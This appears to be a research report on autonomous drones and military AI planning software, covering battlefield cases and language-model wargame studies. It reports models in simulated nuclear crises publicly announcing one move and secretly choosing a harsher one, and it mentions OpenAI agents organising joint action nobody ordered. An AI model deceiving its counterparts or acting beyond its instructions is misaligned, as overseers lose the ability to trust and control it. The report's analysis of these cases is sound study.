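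An army whose drones are being jammed can keep a human in control by having each drone trail a fibre-optic cable, which no jammer can block. Both armies turned to such cables in 2024 and 2025, while machine vision was still unreliable. But the cable adds weight and shortens the drone's range, and each drone still needs its own operator. Operators are scarce. One Ukrainian brigade lost up to 70 percent of its drone operators in a single week, according to The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine*. An army that is short of operators as well as jammed has a much stronger reason to let a drone select its own targets.

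### What recognition software can tell

Recognition software learns from pictures that people have labelled. In flight, it scores how well each object in the camera's view fits a target profile. Engineers set a threshold, and the drone treats any object that scores above it as a target. If they raise the threshold, the drone will spare more civilian trucks but also miss more military ones.

Suppose the software flags 90 percent of military trucks and wrongly flags 2 percent of civilian ones. On a dirt track that only soldiers use, every truck it flags is military. On a city road with 10 military trucks and 490 civilian ones, it flags 9 military trucks and about 10 civilian ones. The software's error rates are the same in both places, but more than half of its targets on the city road are civilian. Whoever decides where to send the drone therefore greatly influences whom it kills.

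Real software has made cruder errors. The Institute for the Study of War describes footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet loitering munition locked onto an armoured vehicle, then swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. A Ukrainian manufacturer said in May 2025 that the cameras on small piloted drones could not recognise targets from 500 metres away.

Better cameras would reduce such errors, but they wouldn't help when the relevant facts aren't visible. Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* points out that armoured vehicles and howitzers are fairly easy to recognise because little else looks like them. But both armies also drive to the front in ordinary civilian cars, and a drone could hardly tell such a car from a family's unless it saw uniformed soldiers getting in.

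Mariarosaria Taddeo, a professor of digital ethics and defence technologies at Oxford, argued in France 24's *'Civilians will be put in harm's way' expert warns* (2026) that fully autonomous drones "are fully indiscriminate" and would not distinguish a combatant from a child. This is right about a drone ordered to attack everything in an area, which was the case she was discussing, but too strong for software that recognises only tanks. Such software distinguishes between kinds of object, but it cannot detect that a tank's crew is trying to surrender unless someone has also trained it to recognise surrender.

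### Libya, and the test near Bakhmut

Claims that drones have chosen human targets go back at least to Libya in 2020. A United Nations panel of experts wrote in 2021 that drones had hunted down retreating fighters loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar. It named the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter, as one of the weapons and said it could attack without a data link. But the panel didn't establish that a Kargu-2 had picked a target by itself there, or that one had killed anybody, and the manufacturer said that an operator has to approve each attack. The episode remains disputed and is weak evidence that software had selected a human target by 2020.

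Alexander Kokhanovskyy has made a more specific claim. Smith's *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update* describes him as a professional gamer and wealthy games entrepreneur who now has a drone startup. At a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy, he told the magazine New Scientist about a test that had taken place two years earlier. The magazine published his account on 10 June 2026, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026).

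By this account, Ukrainian forces launched ten quadcopters toward the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, then switched them to an onboard mode that he called "Terminator", in which they searched a defined area for targets. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) quotes him as saying, "There is no connection to the drone at all, you cannot see the video." Afterwards, people flew piloted drones over the area and concluded that the ten had killed "a couple of soldiers" and destroyed a truck.

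The evidence for this is thin. No footage shows the drones striking anything, according to SOFX's *Ukraine's AI-powered Terminator drones made first killings without human control*, so the result depends on what the piloted drones found later. Artillery or an ordinary drone could also have killed the two soldiers, because Chasiv Yar was heavily contested. A recording of the same ground just before the test would help rule this out, but none of the accounts mentions one. The Ukrainian government has not confirmed the test and probably won't, according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), because its official position is that it doesn't field such weapons.

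The test probably took place roughly as Kokhanovskyy described, but his account alone isn't enough to establish that the drones killed the two soldiers. He makes drones and has an obvious interest in making them sound formidable. Still, a truck and two soldiers is a modest result for ten drones, and someone inventing a story to sell them would probably have claimed more. He was also describing something that Ukraine prohibits, since its rules bar drones from autonomously carrying out the final stage of an attack on people. Other officials at the event said that the government was discussing with defence companies whether to relax those rules.

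Accounts also differ slightly on the drones' orders. *Line Crossed?* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) says they were instructed to destroy everything they encountered, while Smith says they searched for targets. The first can't be literally true, because the drones would then have attacked trees. The software must have had some target profile, though perhaps one as broad as "person or vehicle". If so, the people who drew the boundary had in effect decided that anyone inside it was an enemy. Small Wars Journal calls the ten drones a small swarm, but none of the accounts describes them exchanging information, so by this report's definition they may have been ten separate autonomous weapons.

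Kateryna Bondar of CSIS had earlier told Nover in *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots* that nobody was deploying "killer robots" on the battlefield in Ukraine yet. If Kokhanovskyy is right, the test had probably happened by then, but both may be right because a secret test on one day isn't deployment in the ordinary sense.

### Russia's V2U

The V2U is a Russian loitering munition that carries a warhead of about three kilograms. Its first known use in combat was in Ukraine's Sumy region in February 2025. That June, HUR, Ukraine's military intelligence directorate, announced that the drone can search for and select targets by itself. HUR had captured examples, each with a good camera and a small computer powerful enough to run recognition software. These findings show what the drone could do, which may differ from what it did in any particular attack.

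Most public information about how the V2U is used comes from Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian electronic warfare expert known as Flash, who has inspected recovered drones. In May 2025 he estimated that 30 to 50 were flying each day across several parts of the front, and thought Russia was using the flights to train the software. They often flew in small groups. The Russian drones with marked wings, which earlier looked like a possible test of swarm coordination, were probably V2Us.

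One attack has drawn more attention than the others. Beskrestnov reported that seven V2Us arrived over Velykyi Burluk, a village in the Kharkiv region, formed a circle, and then dived at vehicles near a parcel office and at people in a nearby market. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) offers two explanations for why the drones would have chosen these targets, if they did. The software may have been unable to tell civilian vehicles from military ones, or the Russians may have programmed it to attack civilian vehicles because Ukrainian soldiers use them. In the second case, the software would have worked as intended, and people would have decided to treat such vehicles as targets.

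CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* makes a stronger claim about the same attack, that the group "deviated from a preplanned mission" after detecting a concentration of vehicles and civilians. If that is right, the software changed part of the mission plan as well as selecting the targets. But CSIS doesn't explain how anyone outside the Russian unit knew what the plan had been. An observer on the ground would have seen the same seven drones circle and dive if the Russians had sent them to hunt for vehicles in that village.

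It isn't certain that the drones were out of human control either. CSIS infers that the V2U is fully autonomous largely because recovered drones lacked the parts an operator would need to control them. But it also reports that V2Us intercepted in June and July 2025 had mobile-phone modems, and that only those from October and November had none. HUR said an operator could fly the drone by hand through the modem. The attack on Velykyi Burluk happened in May, when the drones probably still had modems, so a person may have seen the market on a screen and chosen it. The later V2Us are more likely to have selected their own targets, because nobody could have steered them after launch.

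CSIS also thinks the drones may coordinate without radio by using cameras to recognise one another's wing markings, though it concedes that it can't confirm this inference. When Ukrainian defences shoot one down, the rest reportedly take evasive action and regroup, which resembles flocking.

### Had the V2U already killed civilians?

Statements from CSIS seem to conflict on when autonomous Russian drones first killed civilians. Its paper on Russian drones attributes "civilian casualties" to the V2U, whose best-known attack was in May 2025. But Bondar, who works at CSIS, called the July 2026 strike in Zaporizhzhia the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians.

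The two CSIS statements probably differ only because "casualties" includes the wounded. CSIS doesn't say that a V2U killed anyone, and gives no number of victims. Long War Journal describes the attack on the market without reporting any dead or injured, and Calibre Defence calls it an "attempted strike". The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) says nobody had reported deaths from Russia's earlier tests of drones that choose their own targets. V2Us may well have injured civilians, but there is no documented death from one.

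V2Us may still have killed civilians. At 30 a day, they would have made about 2,700 flights in three months, over places that many other drones were also attacking. An investigator who found a crater and drone fragments might not have known which kind of drone had struck, let alone whether a person had been flying it. In *Deadly drones* (2025), United Nations monitors found that most short-range drone attacks that harmed civilians involved piloted drones whose operators could see and select their targets. Those statistics could easily include people killed by V2Us.

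### The gas station in Zaporizhzhia

The Molniya is a Russian attack drone cheap enough to use in large numbers. CSIS counts about 2,200 launches of one version, the Molniya-2, in September 2025. Those drones used machine vision that requires an operator to lock onto a target first. Zakharchenko (2026) reported on 3 July, in *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia*, that Russia was sending a new AI-controlled version over Zaporizhzhia and that ordinary drone detectors might give no early warning of it.

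Three days later, one of these drones exploded near a gas station in Zaporizhzhia, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. The New York Times published an investigation on 24 August, drawing on Ukrainian officials, drone experts and the forensic investigators who had examined the wreckage. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) describes the evidence in some detail.

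The drone was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals. The drones had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator. This is good evidence that nobody could steer or stop them after launch, but it doesn't show that they chose their targets, since they might have been flying to a preset point.

Investigators also found small Nvidia computers in the drones. Nvidia confirmed from the newspaper's photographs that they were its product, a civilian module for robots that costs a few hundred dollars. This too is consistent with several explanations, because the drones could have used the computers to navigate by comparing the ground with stored images.

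The direct evidence of target selection is the software. Ukrainian officials said the computer in the drone that struck the city was unencrypted, so their experts could read its code and see what kinds of object it had learned to recognise and attack. If they read it correctly, the drone was built to select targets. The reporters saw the wreckage of two other drones from the attack, but the newspaper's article doesn't show the one that killed the three people, so the claim that it selected its own target depends on the Ukrainian investigators' account.

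According to that account, operators directed the drone to a particular gas station. Its software, reportedly trained to recognise propane tanks, was meant to choose the exact target near the end of the flight. But the drone failed to get around a building near the station, hit a wall and exploded before reaching its target, scattering shrapnel, according to CNN Brasil's *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia* (2026).

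The drone hit neither the gas station nor a propane tank, and nothing reported suggests that faulty recognition, such as mistaking a person for a tank, caused the deaths. The drone failed at steering, the lowest of the five levels of decision, after people had chosen to send an explosive at a gas station in a city. A pilot might have seen the wall and avoided it, or might have crashed as well. If the software had worked perfectly, the drone would have exploded against a propane tank, which could easily have killed the same three people or more. Who is legally liable for the deaths is a separate question.

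It is also debatable whether this Molniya selected its target in the American directive's sense. If the gas station was the target and the propane tank only the point to aim at, just as a missile might aim for an armoured vehicle's engine, then the operator chose the target and the drone was only semi-autonomous. But if the software would have dived at any propane tank it recognised on the way, or searched elsewhere for one when it found none at the station, it was selecting targets. The public accounts don't settle this, but they do support the narrower conclusion that the software was meant to choose which object at the station to hit and that no person could overrule it.

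Headlines about the "first" such killing need the same care. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) limits the claim to deaths inflicted by Russia without a human in the loop, and Bondar limits hers to civilians. Both limits are necessary because, if Kokhanovskyy is right, the drones near Bakhmut had killed soldiers two years earlier. Ukraine is also still testing such systems. Mykhailo Fedorov, its former defence minister, said in July 2026 that its forces were conducting tests in Russian-annexed Crimea of AI that selects targets independently. Meduza knew of no reported deaths from those tests when it published its summary in August.

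### Two cases outside combat

*This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, September 2026) reports a Swedish trial in which a drone selected a target and hit it with a bomb. The drone's software relied on a map that people had drawn of the ground below, which makes the trial a useful comparison with the combat cases.

The same month, Anthropic's report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described a more ambitious project, in which a small team in Russia, probably freelancers, used the company's AI model, Claude, to write software for a swarm of attack drones. Anthropic banned their accounts.

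The team wanted a small language model on board to control whether the drones attacked, kept watching or returned to base. The model could select targets, including people, and order the detonation without human involvement. When to attack and when to return are mission-planning decisions, so the design automated a higher level of decision than a drone that only selects a target such as a truck. Another program, trained on combat footage from Ukraine, sorted targets into "enemy" and "friendly". Anthropic doesn't mention a class for civilians, and if there was none, the program could not have labeled them correctly.

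The project got as far as simulations and loading some of the code onto circuit boards. Anthropic describes no test flight or use in combat. It could observe the engineers' work in progress, though only what they did with Claude, whereas investigators usually have to work back from wreckage. Anthropic could not verify the team's claim to have money from the Russian defence ministry and two state-backed technology funds, and it judges that the team was not a state entity. The case shows that a few freelancers with access to a commercial AI model tried to build a swarm that would decide whom to kill, but not that such a swarm would work.

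### Which decisions people made

The table breaks these cases down by the five levels of decision. Goal and strategy share a column because people set both in every case. For comparison, the last row shows the older Molniya, which Russia was already using in large numbers.

| Case | Goal and strategy | Mission plan | Target selection | Movement and timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libya, 2020 | People | People | Disputed | Unclear |
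| Test near Bakhmut, about 2024 | People | People chose the area and the number of drones | Software, by the drone maker's account | Software |
| V2U at Velykyi Burluk, 2025 | People | People, though CSIS thinks the drones departed from the plan | Probably software, but an operator may have had a link | Software or an operator |
| Molniya in Zaporizhzhia, 2026 | People | People chose the gas station | Software was to pick a propane tank there | Software, which failed to avoid a building |
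| Swedish trial, 2026 | People | People drew the map | Software | Unclear |
| Russian freelance project, 2026 (never flown, as far as is known) | People | People, but software was to decide when to attack, observe or return | Meant for software, including the choice of people | Meant for software, including detonation |
| Molniya with an operator's lock, 2024–25 | People | People | People | Software, in the last stretch |

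In only two rows of the table does software decide any part of the mission plan. One of them relies on a guess about what the Russians had ordered, and the other describes a design that may never have flown.

Most drones in the war fit the last row of the table. The Cipher Brief finds that full autonomy "remains rare" and that most systems use software to navigate through jamming, avoid collisions or fly the final approach rather than to select targets. Meduza reports that until August 2026, armies had used machine vision at scale only to follow a target that an operator had already chosen. Beskrestnov's estimate for the V2U comes to between 900 and 1,500 flights a month, which is a lot for an experimental weapon but small next to the millions of attack drones for which Ukraine alone set aside money in 2025. The waves of Molniyas over Zaporizhzhia may be an early sign that drones selecting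 their own targets are becoming more common.

The Cipher Brief's clearest example of a weapon that attacks without a person approving each target is Ukraine's Octopus, a defensive interceptor designed to find and destroy incoming drones. Ukraine made it autonomous because a person might approve each shot too late in a mass attack. The drones it targets have no one on board, so a recognition error is less likely to kill someone than it would be on a road used by civilians, although falling wreckage could still hurt people.

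## Whether any military system today chooses a strategy

People chose the strategy in every drone attack described so far, even where software picked the target. Other software deals with strategy in simulated wars and military headquarters. The remaining question is whether any of it has gone from proposing a strategy to carrying one out.

### What would count as evidence

Suppose the general staff defending Selin, the invented port, handed its drones to a program and told it only to keep the invader out. An investigator would have good grounds for saying that the program chose a strategy if it did four things:

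1. It compared different ways to reach the goal, such as starving the invader's tanks of fuel or destroying the bridges in their path. Comparing two roads on which to hunt fuel tankers wouldn't be enough, because both belong to the same strategy.
2. It anticipated the opponent. Before settling on the fuel supply, it took into account that the convoys would probably start moving at night.
3. It committed forces. Armed drones took off because of its choice, and no person had to approve that choice.
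4. It changed course without being told. When the invader began bringing fuel in by barge, it gave up the roads and turned to the bridges, though nobody had ordered this or written a rule about barges.

A program that compares options and anticipates their outcomes but does not commit forces is an adviser, because a person can still refuse its plan. In ordinary speech, a chief of staff whose plan the president signs has chosen the strategy, but the president still made a decision by signing. That may no longer be true if the president signs every plan without reading it.

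Drones that only follow rules written in advance are carrying out the military staff's strategy, however resourceful they look. Someone watching them couldn't tell whether the staff or the program had chosen the strategy. The useful evidence would be in the records of the order people gave, the alternatives the program scored, and any approval before the drones took off.

### Games and simulated crises

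Software has compared plans and anticipated opponents in games for years. DeepMind's AlphaStar learned the computer war game StarCraft II from human matches and then by playing against versions of itself, and it reached the game's highest league in 2019. In 2022, Meta's Cicero finished in about the top tenth of players in an online league of Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances and then move at the same time. Cicero had to predict the other players' moves and write messages to win them over. Both programs moved their own pieces and adjusted as they went, so within the game they did all four things. But their designers had given them the goal and also a complete list of legal moves, which a general doesn't have.

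Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can play strategic roles without training for a particular game. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against one another in simulated nuclear crises. In each game, the players led two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

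Each turn, the two players chose simultaneously from 30 options, which ranged from complete surrender through diplomatic pressure and conventional attack to all-out nuclear war. Before choosing, each model had to assess the situation and forecast its opponent's next move. It then publicly announced a move and privately chose its real one, which could be different.

Payne gave each option a number that the models couldn't see, up to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. In games without a deadline, Claude's forecasts missed by 85 points on average, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. Claude also seemed to use its reputation. At low levels of escalation it did what it had announced 84 percent of the time, but at middle levels 70 percent of its moves were harsher than announced.

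The forecasts tended to fail when the opponent changed its behaviour, which is when a strategist most needs them. In one game Claude had almost won by the eleventh of twelve turns and read GPT-5.2's restraint as weakness. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against the other models but won six of the eight with a deadline. Payne concedes that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed.

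The models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. Eight of the 30 options involved giving something up, and no model picked one, even when losing. Gemini chose all-out nuclear war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice. In the main text, Payne attributes both cases to a rule that occasionally escalated a move by accident, though some footnotes describe them as the model's own choice.

Some of this tendency to escalate comes from the game's design. The player who escalates further generally gains territory, and a large enough lead in territory wins outright. At least one scenario told a player that the opportunity might not come again. The briefing also described one of the leaders as unpredictable, and Gemini then wrote that its unpredictability was "a tool, not just a trait". Payne replies that the models played both sides and kept their own styles. That fairly answers the claim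 that the briefing explains the differences between models, but it doesn't explain why all of them preferred nuclear weapons to a small concession.

These faults matter less to the narrower question of whether the models can choose a strategy. The models compared options and anticipated an opponent, even if the program required them to, and GPT-5.2 changed its approach when time was running out. No real forces moved, and Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics.

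### How steady the models' choices are

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that Rivera and colleagues tested five language models in 2024 and that all five escalated at first. A 2025 experiment with twelve newer models gave similar results, according to the same paper. Later work has focused on whether a model makes the same choice twice.

Language models often give different answers to the same crisis prompt. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight American and Chinese models on 151 scenarios, varying which country the model advised and how the text framed the danger. Each version was run five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In a crisis, a model could recommend not escalating, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force. The share of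 answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear force ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese models. All five runs agreed on only 43 percent of the crisis prompts.

A commander who disliked a model's advice could therefore often get different advice by asking again. A human adviser might also waver between two reasonable options, and unpredictability is sometimes useful against an opponent, so this inconsistency doesn't quite prove bad strategy. But these were single multiple-choice questions in which no opponent moved, so they test how a model weighs options and very little else. Jensen works at CSIS, and several co-authors work at Scale AI, which sells planning software to the Pentagon. If that interest had biased the results, they would probably be more reassuring.

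The wording of a prompt can also change what a model chooses. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) describes a game in which eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, played out a dispute over Greenland. All eight escalated more when the prompt primed them to think about coercion, and legal or moral framing strongly reduced escalation. "Escalation" here includes harsh rhetoric and economic pressure as well as military moves, so it is much milder than in Payne's games.

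The language a model reasons in can also affect what it recommends. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) tested nine models on a contest over an invented resource in which only one country had nuclear weapons. Every model saw the same nine rounds of history and made one decision in the tenth, on a scale from doing nothing to launching a nuclear strike. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary, some models recommended a strike far less often when they had to reason in Japanese than in English.

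Whoever writes the prompt thus has a good deal of influence over the strategy, much as the commander in the survey example redirected a drone by changing one number. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) warns against reading such games as predictions of how states would behave. The games are better evidence about the models themselves, and they show that the models can reason about strategy but that their reasoning is easily swayed.

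### Software in military headquarters

The most widely used American system is the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. It combines satellite images, drone video, intelligence reports and the positions of friendly forces on one map. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes how a strike proceeds. Recognition software marks a possible target with a yellow box. The user selects it, and the system proposes and ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could hit it, comparing their distance, fuel and time to strike. The user picks one, orders the strike and watches the result.

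Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco's *Beyond Targeting* (2026) reports that by early 2026 every American combatant command, the headquarters that run operations in a region or field, had licences for Maven. It also reports that 20 people using Maven did targeting work in 2022 that had taken 2,000 people in the 2003 Iraq war. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026) describes its spread since then into logistics and budgeting.

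American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours of the campaign that began in early 2026, and Central Command credits AI tools with helping it manage the data, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that the command also used the language model Claude through Maven.

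Ranking aircraft for a strike is mission planning rather than strategy. The language models may contribute to strategy. CSIS reports that Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at one of the intelligence agencies involved, has said the models can help analysts interpret an adversary's intent and develop courses of action, the military term for outlines of how to carry out a mission. Drafting and comparing several courses of action is strategic work if the mission is broad enough. No public account gives an example from the Iran war of a model proposing the approach that commanders then adopted.

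People approve the output. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, wrote in March that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot". A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but that rate alone can't show whether the approvals were thorough, because many people work in parallel and planners may have chosen much of the list before the war.

Programs that draft whole plans are at an earlier stage. In March 2025 the Pentagon announced Thunderforge, a system that would use language models, simulations and wargames between software agents to help planners (DefenseScoop, 2025). As described, it comes closest to comparing strategies against an opponent who responds. Its maker, Scale AI, now advertises 36 percent faster planning in *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, citing work with the Pacific and European commands. The figure is the company's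 own, and it measures speed rather than the quality of the plans.

The US Army tested another such program, COA-GPT, in a large exercise at Fort Irwin in California in July 2026. Officers draw on a shared map to show what they want, and the program generates courses of action for them to compare. The U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026) calls it an experimental platform, so ordinary units don't yet rely on it. V Corps, an army headquarters, also used AI in an exercise this year and reported much faster decisions, according to *The Brain of the Battlefield*, published by DVIDS, the military's own media service.

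The Pentagon launched Agent Network in June 2026 to scan intelligence continuously and present commanders with options within seconds. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* says that the system "does not autonomously select or strike targets". The office that runs it became the Super Intelligence Office in November, but Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026) reports that, according to the Pentagon, only the name had changed.

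Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) reports two doubts about such agents. Vishal Sikka, a former chief technology officer of the software company SAP, argues that a language model can perform only a limited number of operations for each fragment of text it produces, so it must fail at tasks that need more. That objection is weaker than it seems because a planning program can work in many steps and hand the arithmetic to ordinary software. A defence official raised a more practical doubt, saying that units across the Pentagon were building their own agents and that governing all of them would be nearly impossible. If so, the promise that commanders remain in charge depends on people who may not know what each agent is doing.

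Other countries have comparable software, though less is public about it. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco list Ukraine's Delta and Israel's Gospel and Lavender, which mostly support targeting. They also report that China is experimenting with tactical and strategic decision support. *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (2026) outlines a system for Brazil's armed forces, but nobody has built a prototype yet. The paper recommends limiting how long an agent may work unsupervised because its errors accumulate over a long series of actions.

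### Has anyone joined a planner to a swarm?

The table applies the four-part test to systems from this section and the earlier ones.

| System | Compares ways to reach the goal | Anticipates the opponent | Commits armed force without approval | Changes course without being told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models in Payne's games | Yes | Yes, with bad misses | Only simulated force | Yes, in the simulation |
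| Maven | Ranks weapons, and its language models may help draft courses of action | Helps analysts do so | No, a user orders the strike | Not reported |
| Thunderforge | Meant to help planners do so | Meant to, through simulated wargames | No | Not reported |
| Swarmer's bombers in Ukraine | No | No | No, an operator orders the attack | Only in order and timing |
| The Molniya in Zaporizhzhia | No | No | No, people launched it at a gas station | Only in steering and the choice of a tank |

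None of the real systems meets all four conditions. A swarm connected to a planner might, and the connection could be simple. The commander in the survey example gave two drones a list of three places with a value for each. A language model could write such a list, read the drones' reports and revise the values every few minutes. This combination could meet all four conditions if the drones carried explosives, the model was given only a broad goal, and nobody had to approve the list.

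Researchers have built parts of this in simulation. In *Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm* (2026), a user describes a mission in ordinary language and a language model runs a simulated swarm to carry it out. The test covered four missions and six models, and the models did much better with task-specific planning tools and software that blocked unsafe commands. The user still chose the mission, so the model was only planning how to carry it out.

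*IFPV* (2026) describes a system that comes closer to strategy. A language model writes plans for a military operation, a simulated opponent tries to counter them, and the program scores the results, which help to improve the plan. The system compares plans and anticipates an opponent's response in a recognisably military setting, but the forces exist only in the simulator.

*Consensus Within, Competition Between* (2026) describes a simulation in which teams of models attack and defend a guarded area. Each intruder chooses between heading for one of four gates and evading a suspected nearby defender. The simulation pauses until every model has answered, so slow responses are no disadvantage. A real opponent would keep moving, and a swarm waiting for instructions from a distant computer would also depend on a radio link that jamming could cut.

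Another weakness is performance against human opponents. *Hierarchical Control in Multi-Agent Games* (2026) combined a language model for planning with separately trained software for moving and fighting in a team combat game. The combination beat human teams in 25.6 percent of 90 rounds. Learned software without the planner won 1.1 percent, so the planner helped a great deal, but the people still won most of the time. Because the people were 15 volunteers playing a game, the result is a poor guide to how such a system would do against a trained army.

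Outside simulation, the nearest case is the Russian freelance project that Anthropic uncovered, but its language model would have made part of the mission plan, not the strategy, and the project had no known flight. In the United States, the Orchestrator competition keeps a human operator between the software and the vehicles. The Pentagon's new Autonomous Warfare Command is an organization, not a machine strategist. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that its approved mission is to get large numbers of affordable uncrewed systems into service and that it should reach its first working stage by October 2027.

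None of these cases shows a planner committing real armed drones by itself, but a handful of examples can't rule out such a system elsewhere, especially a secret one. The drone test near Bakhmut stayed out of the news for two years, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco acknowledge that classification limits what they know about American systems. A military could easily hide a trial with ten drones, but routine use would be harder to hide because it would involve many soldiers and leave wreckage for the enemy to examine.

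In July 2026, OpenAI's software agents organised joint action that nobody had ordered. The incident shows that AI agents can do this, but not that any weapon can.

Armies also have less reason to automate strategy than to automate target selection. A jammed drone has seconds to find a target and cannot reach an operator. A general staff deciding whether to attack fuel convoys or bridges usually has hours or days, and it can consult a program without putting it in command. Armies would have more reason to automate strategy if an enemy began changing its whole approach within minutes, because a staff that stopped to approve each new plan might always be responding to the enemy's previous approach.

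## Whether a machine that chooses the means is still a tool

Even if a general staff let a program choose between burning fuel convoys and blowing up bridges, it could still call the program a tool, because people would have supplied the purpose. The argument has two premises:

1. A thing is a tool if its goal comes from outside and it cannot replace that goal.
2. Every known drone receives its goal from people and cannot replace it.

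If both premises are true, every known drone is a tool, however cleverly it chooses the means. Anyone who disagrees has to dispute at least one of the premises.

### Mines, chess programs and dogs

A landmine easily fits the first premise, because an army lays it for a purpose and the mine has no means of forming another. It can outlast that purpose and explode under a farmer thirty years after the war.

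A chess program may find moves that its makers don't understand, but it can't choose a different goal, such as losing to encourage a child. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, made a famous move of this kind in 2016. On the fifth line, it played a type of move that players learn to make only on the third or fourth. Go players were so shocked that they suspected the operator had made a mistake, according to an interview with David Silver of DeepMind that Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) quote in *AI Finds A Way*. AlphaGo won that game, which was the only goal its makers had given it.

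A guard dog is harder to classify. Its owner wants the yard protected, but the dog also wants food and company and may leave the gate to chase a cat. The premise doesn't cover the dog because the dog can drop the task.

A weapon can pursue one goal while serving another. During the Second World War, researchers studied whether bats could carry small firebombs to Japan. Lundgren and Wood mention the project because a broad definition of autonomous weapons would include the bats. A bat looking for a dark place to roost pursues a goal that nobody gave it, while serving the goal of the people who attached the bomb.

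### The officer and the slave

Suppose the general staff defending Selin orders a colonel to stop fuel from reaching the front and lets her choose the method. Regulations forbid her to replace that goal. If "cannot" in the first premise means "is not allowed to", the colonel counts as a tool, which is absurd.

If "cannot" means "is unable to", the premise no longer covers her, because she could refuse, desert or surrender. This reading is better, but it still fails for some people, such as a child soldier whose captors have terrorised him until disobedience no longer occurs to him. His goals come from outside and he is unable to replace them, but he is their victim and not a mere tool.

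Aristotle classified some human beings as tools. In the first book of the *Politics*, he divides instruments into lifeless ones, such as a ship pilot's rudder, and living ones, such as the pilot's lookout. He calls a slave a living possession and ranks the slave above all other instruments. He knew that such instruments could have wide discretion, since he mentions stewards who run the household while the master is busy with philosophy or politics.

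Aristotle also imagined instruments that do their own work, "obeying or anticipating the will of others". If shuttles could weave without a hand to guide them, he writes, masters would not need slaves. A drone that finds a fuel tanker without a pilot's help is close to what he imagined, and he would presumably have called it an instrument. But his category of instruments also includes slaves, so it is too broad to show that a drone is only a tool.

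Aristotle's own description of slaves suggests what is wrong with calling them tools. He grants that a slave can follow reasons, which he thinks animals cannot. Later in the book, he adds that a slave needs enough virtue not to fail in his duty through cowardice. Unlike a rudder, someone who needs courage to carry out an order has something to lose and might act otherwise.

The objection dates back at least to Aristotle, who reports that some people thought slavery existed only by law, was contrary to nature, and was unjust. He replies that some people are slaves by nature because their souls are inferior, but he concedes that the beauty of a soul can't be seen.

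### What the first premise leaves out

The first premise leaves out that the colonel and the slave understand what their task is for, can refuse it for their own reasons, and have interests that using them may harm.

Understanding alone wouldn't make a program more than a tool. A planning program might explain perfectly why an army without fuel will halt, and still carry out every order it received. *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* (2018) sets a lower standard for agency. It treats a machine as an agent if the reasons the machine gives can explain its behaviour, even when engineers can also explain that behaviour mechanically. It points out that people have denied the agency of humans of other races and religions who plainly acted for reasons.

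That warning is fair and applies to Aristotle. But language models now produce reasons for almost anything, and it is hard to tell whether the stated reasons caused the behaviour. The models in Payne's simulated nuclear crises had to assess the situation before each move. Even if those assessments guided their moves, they were reasons for a threat or a strike within a contest Payne had designed.

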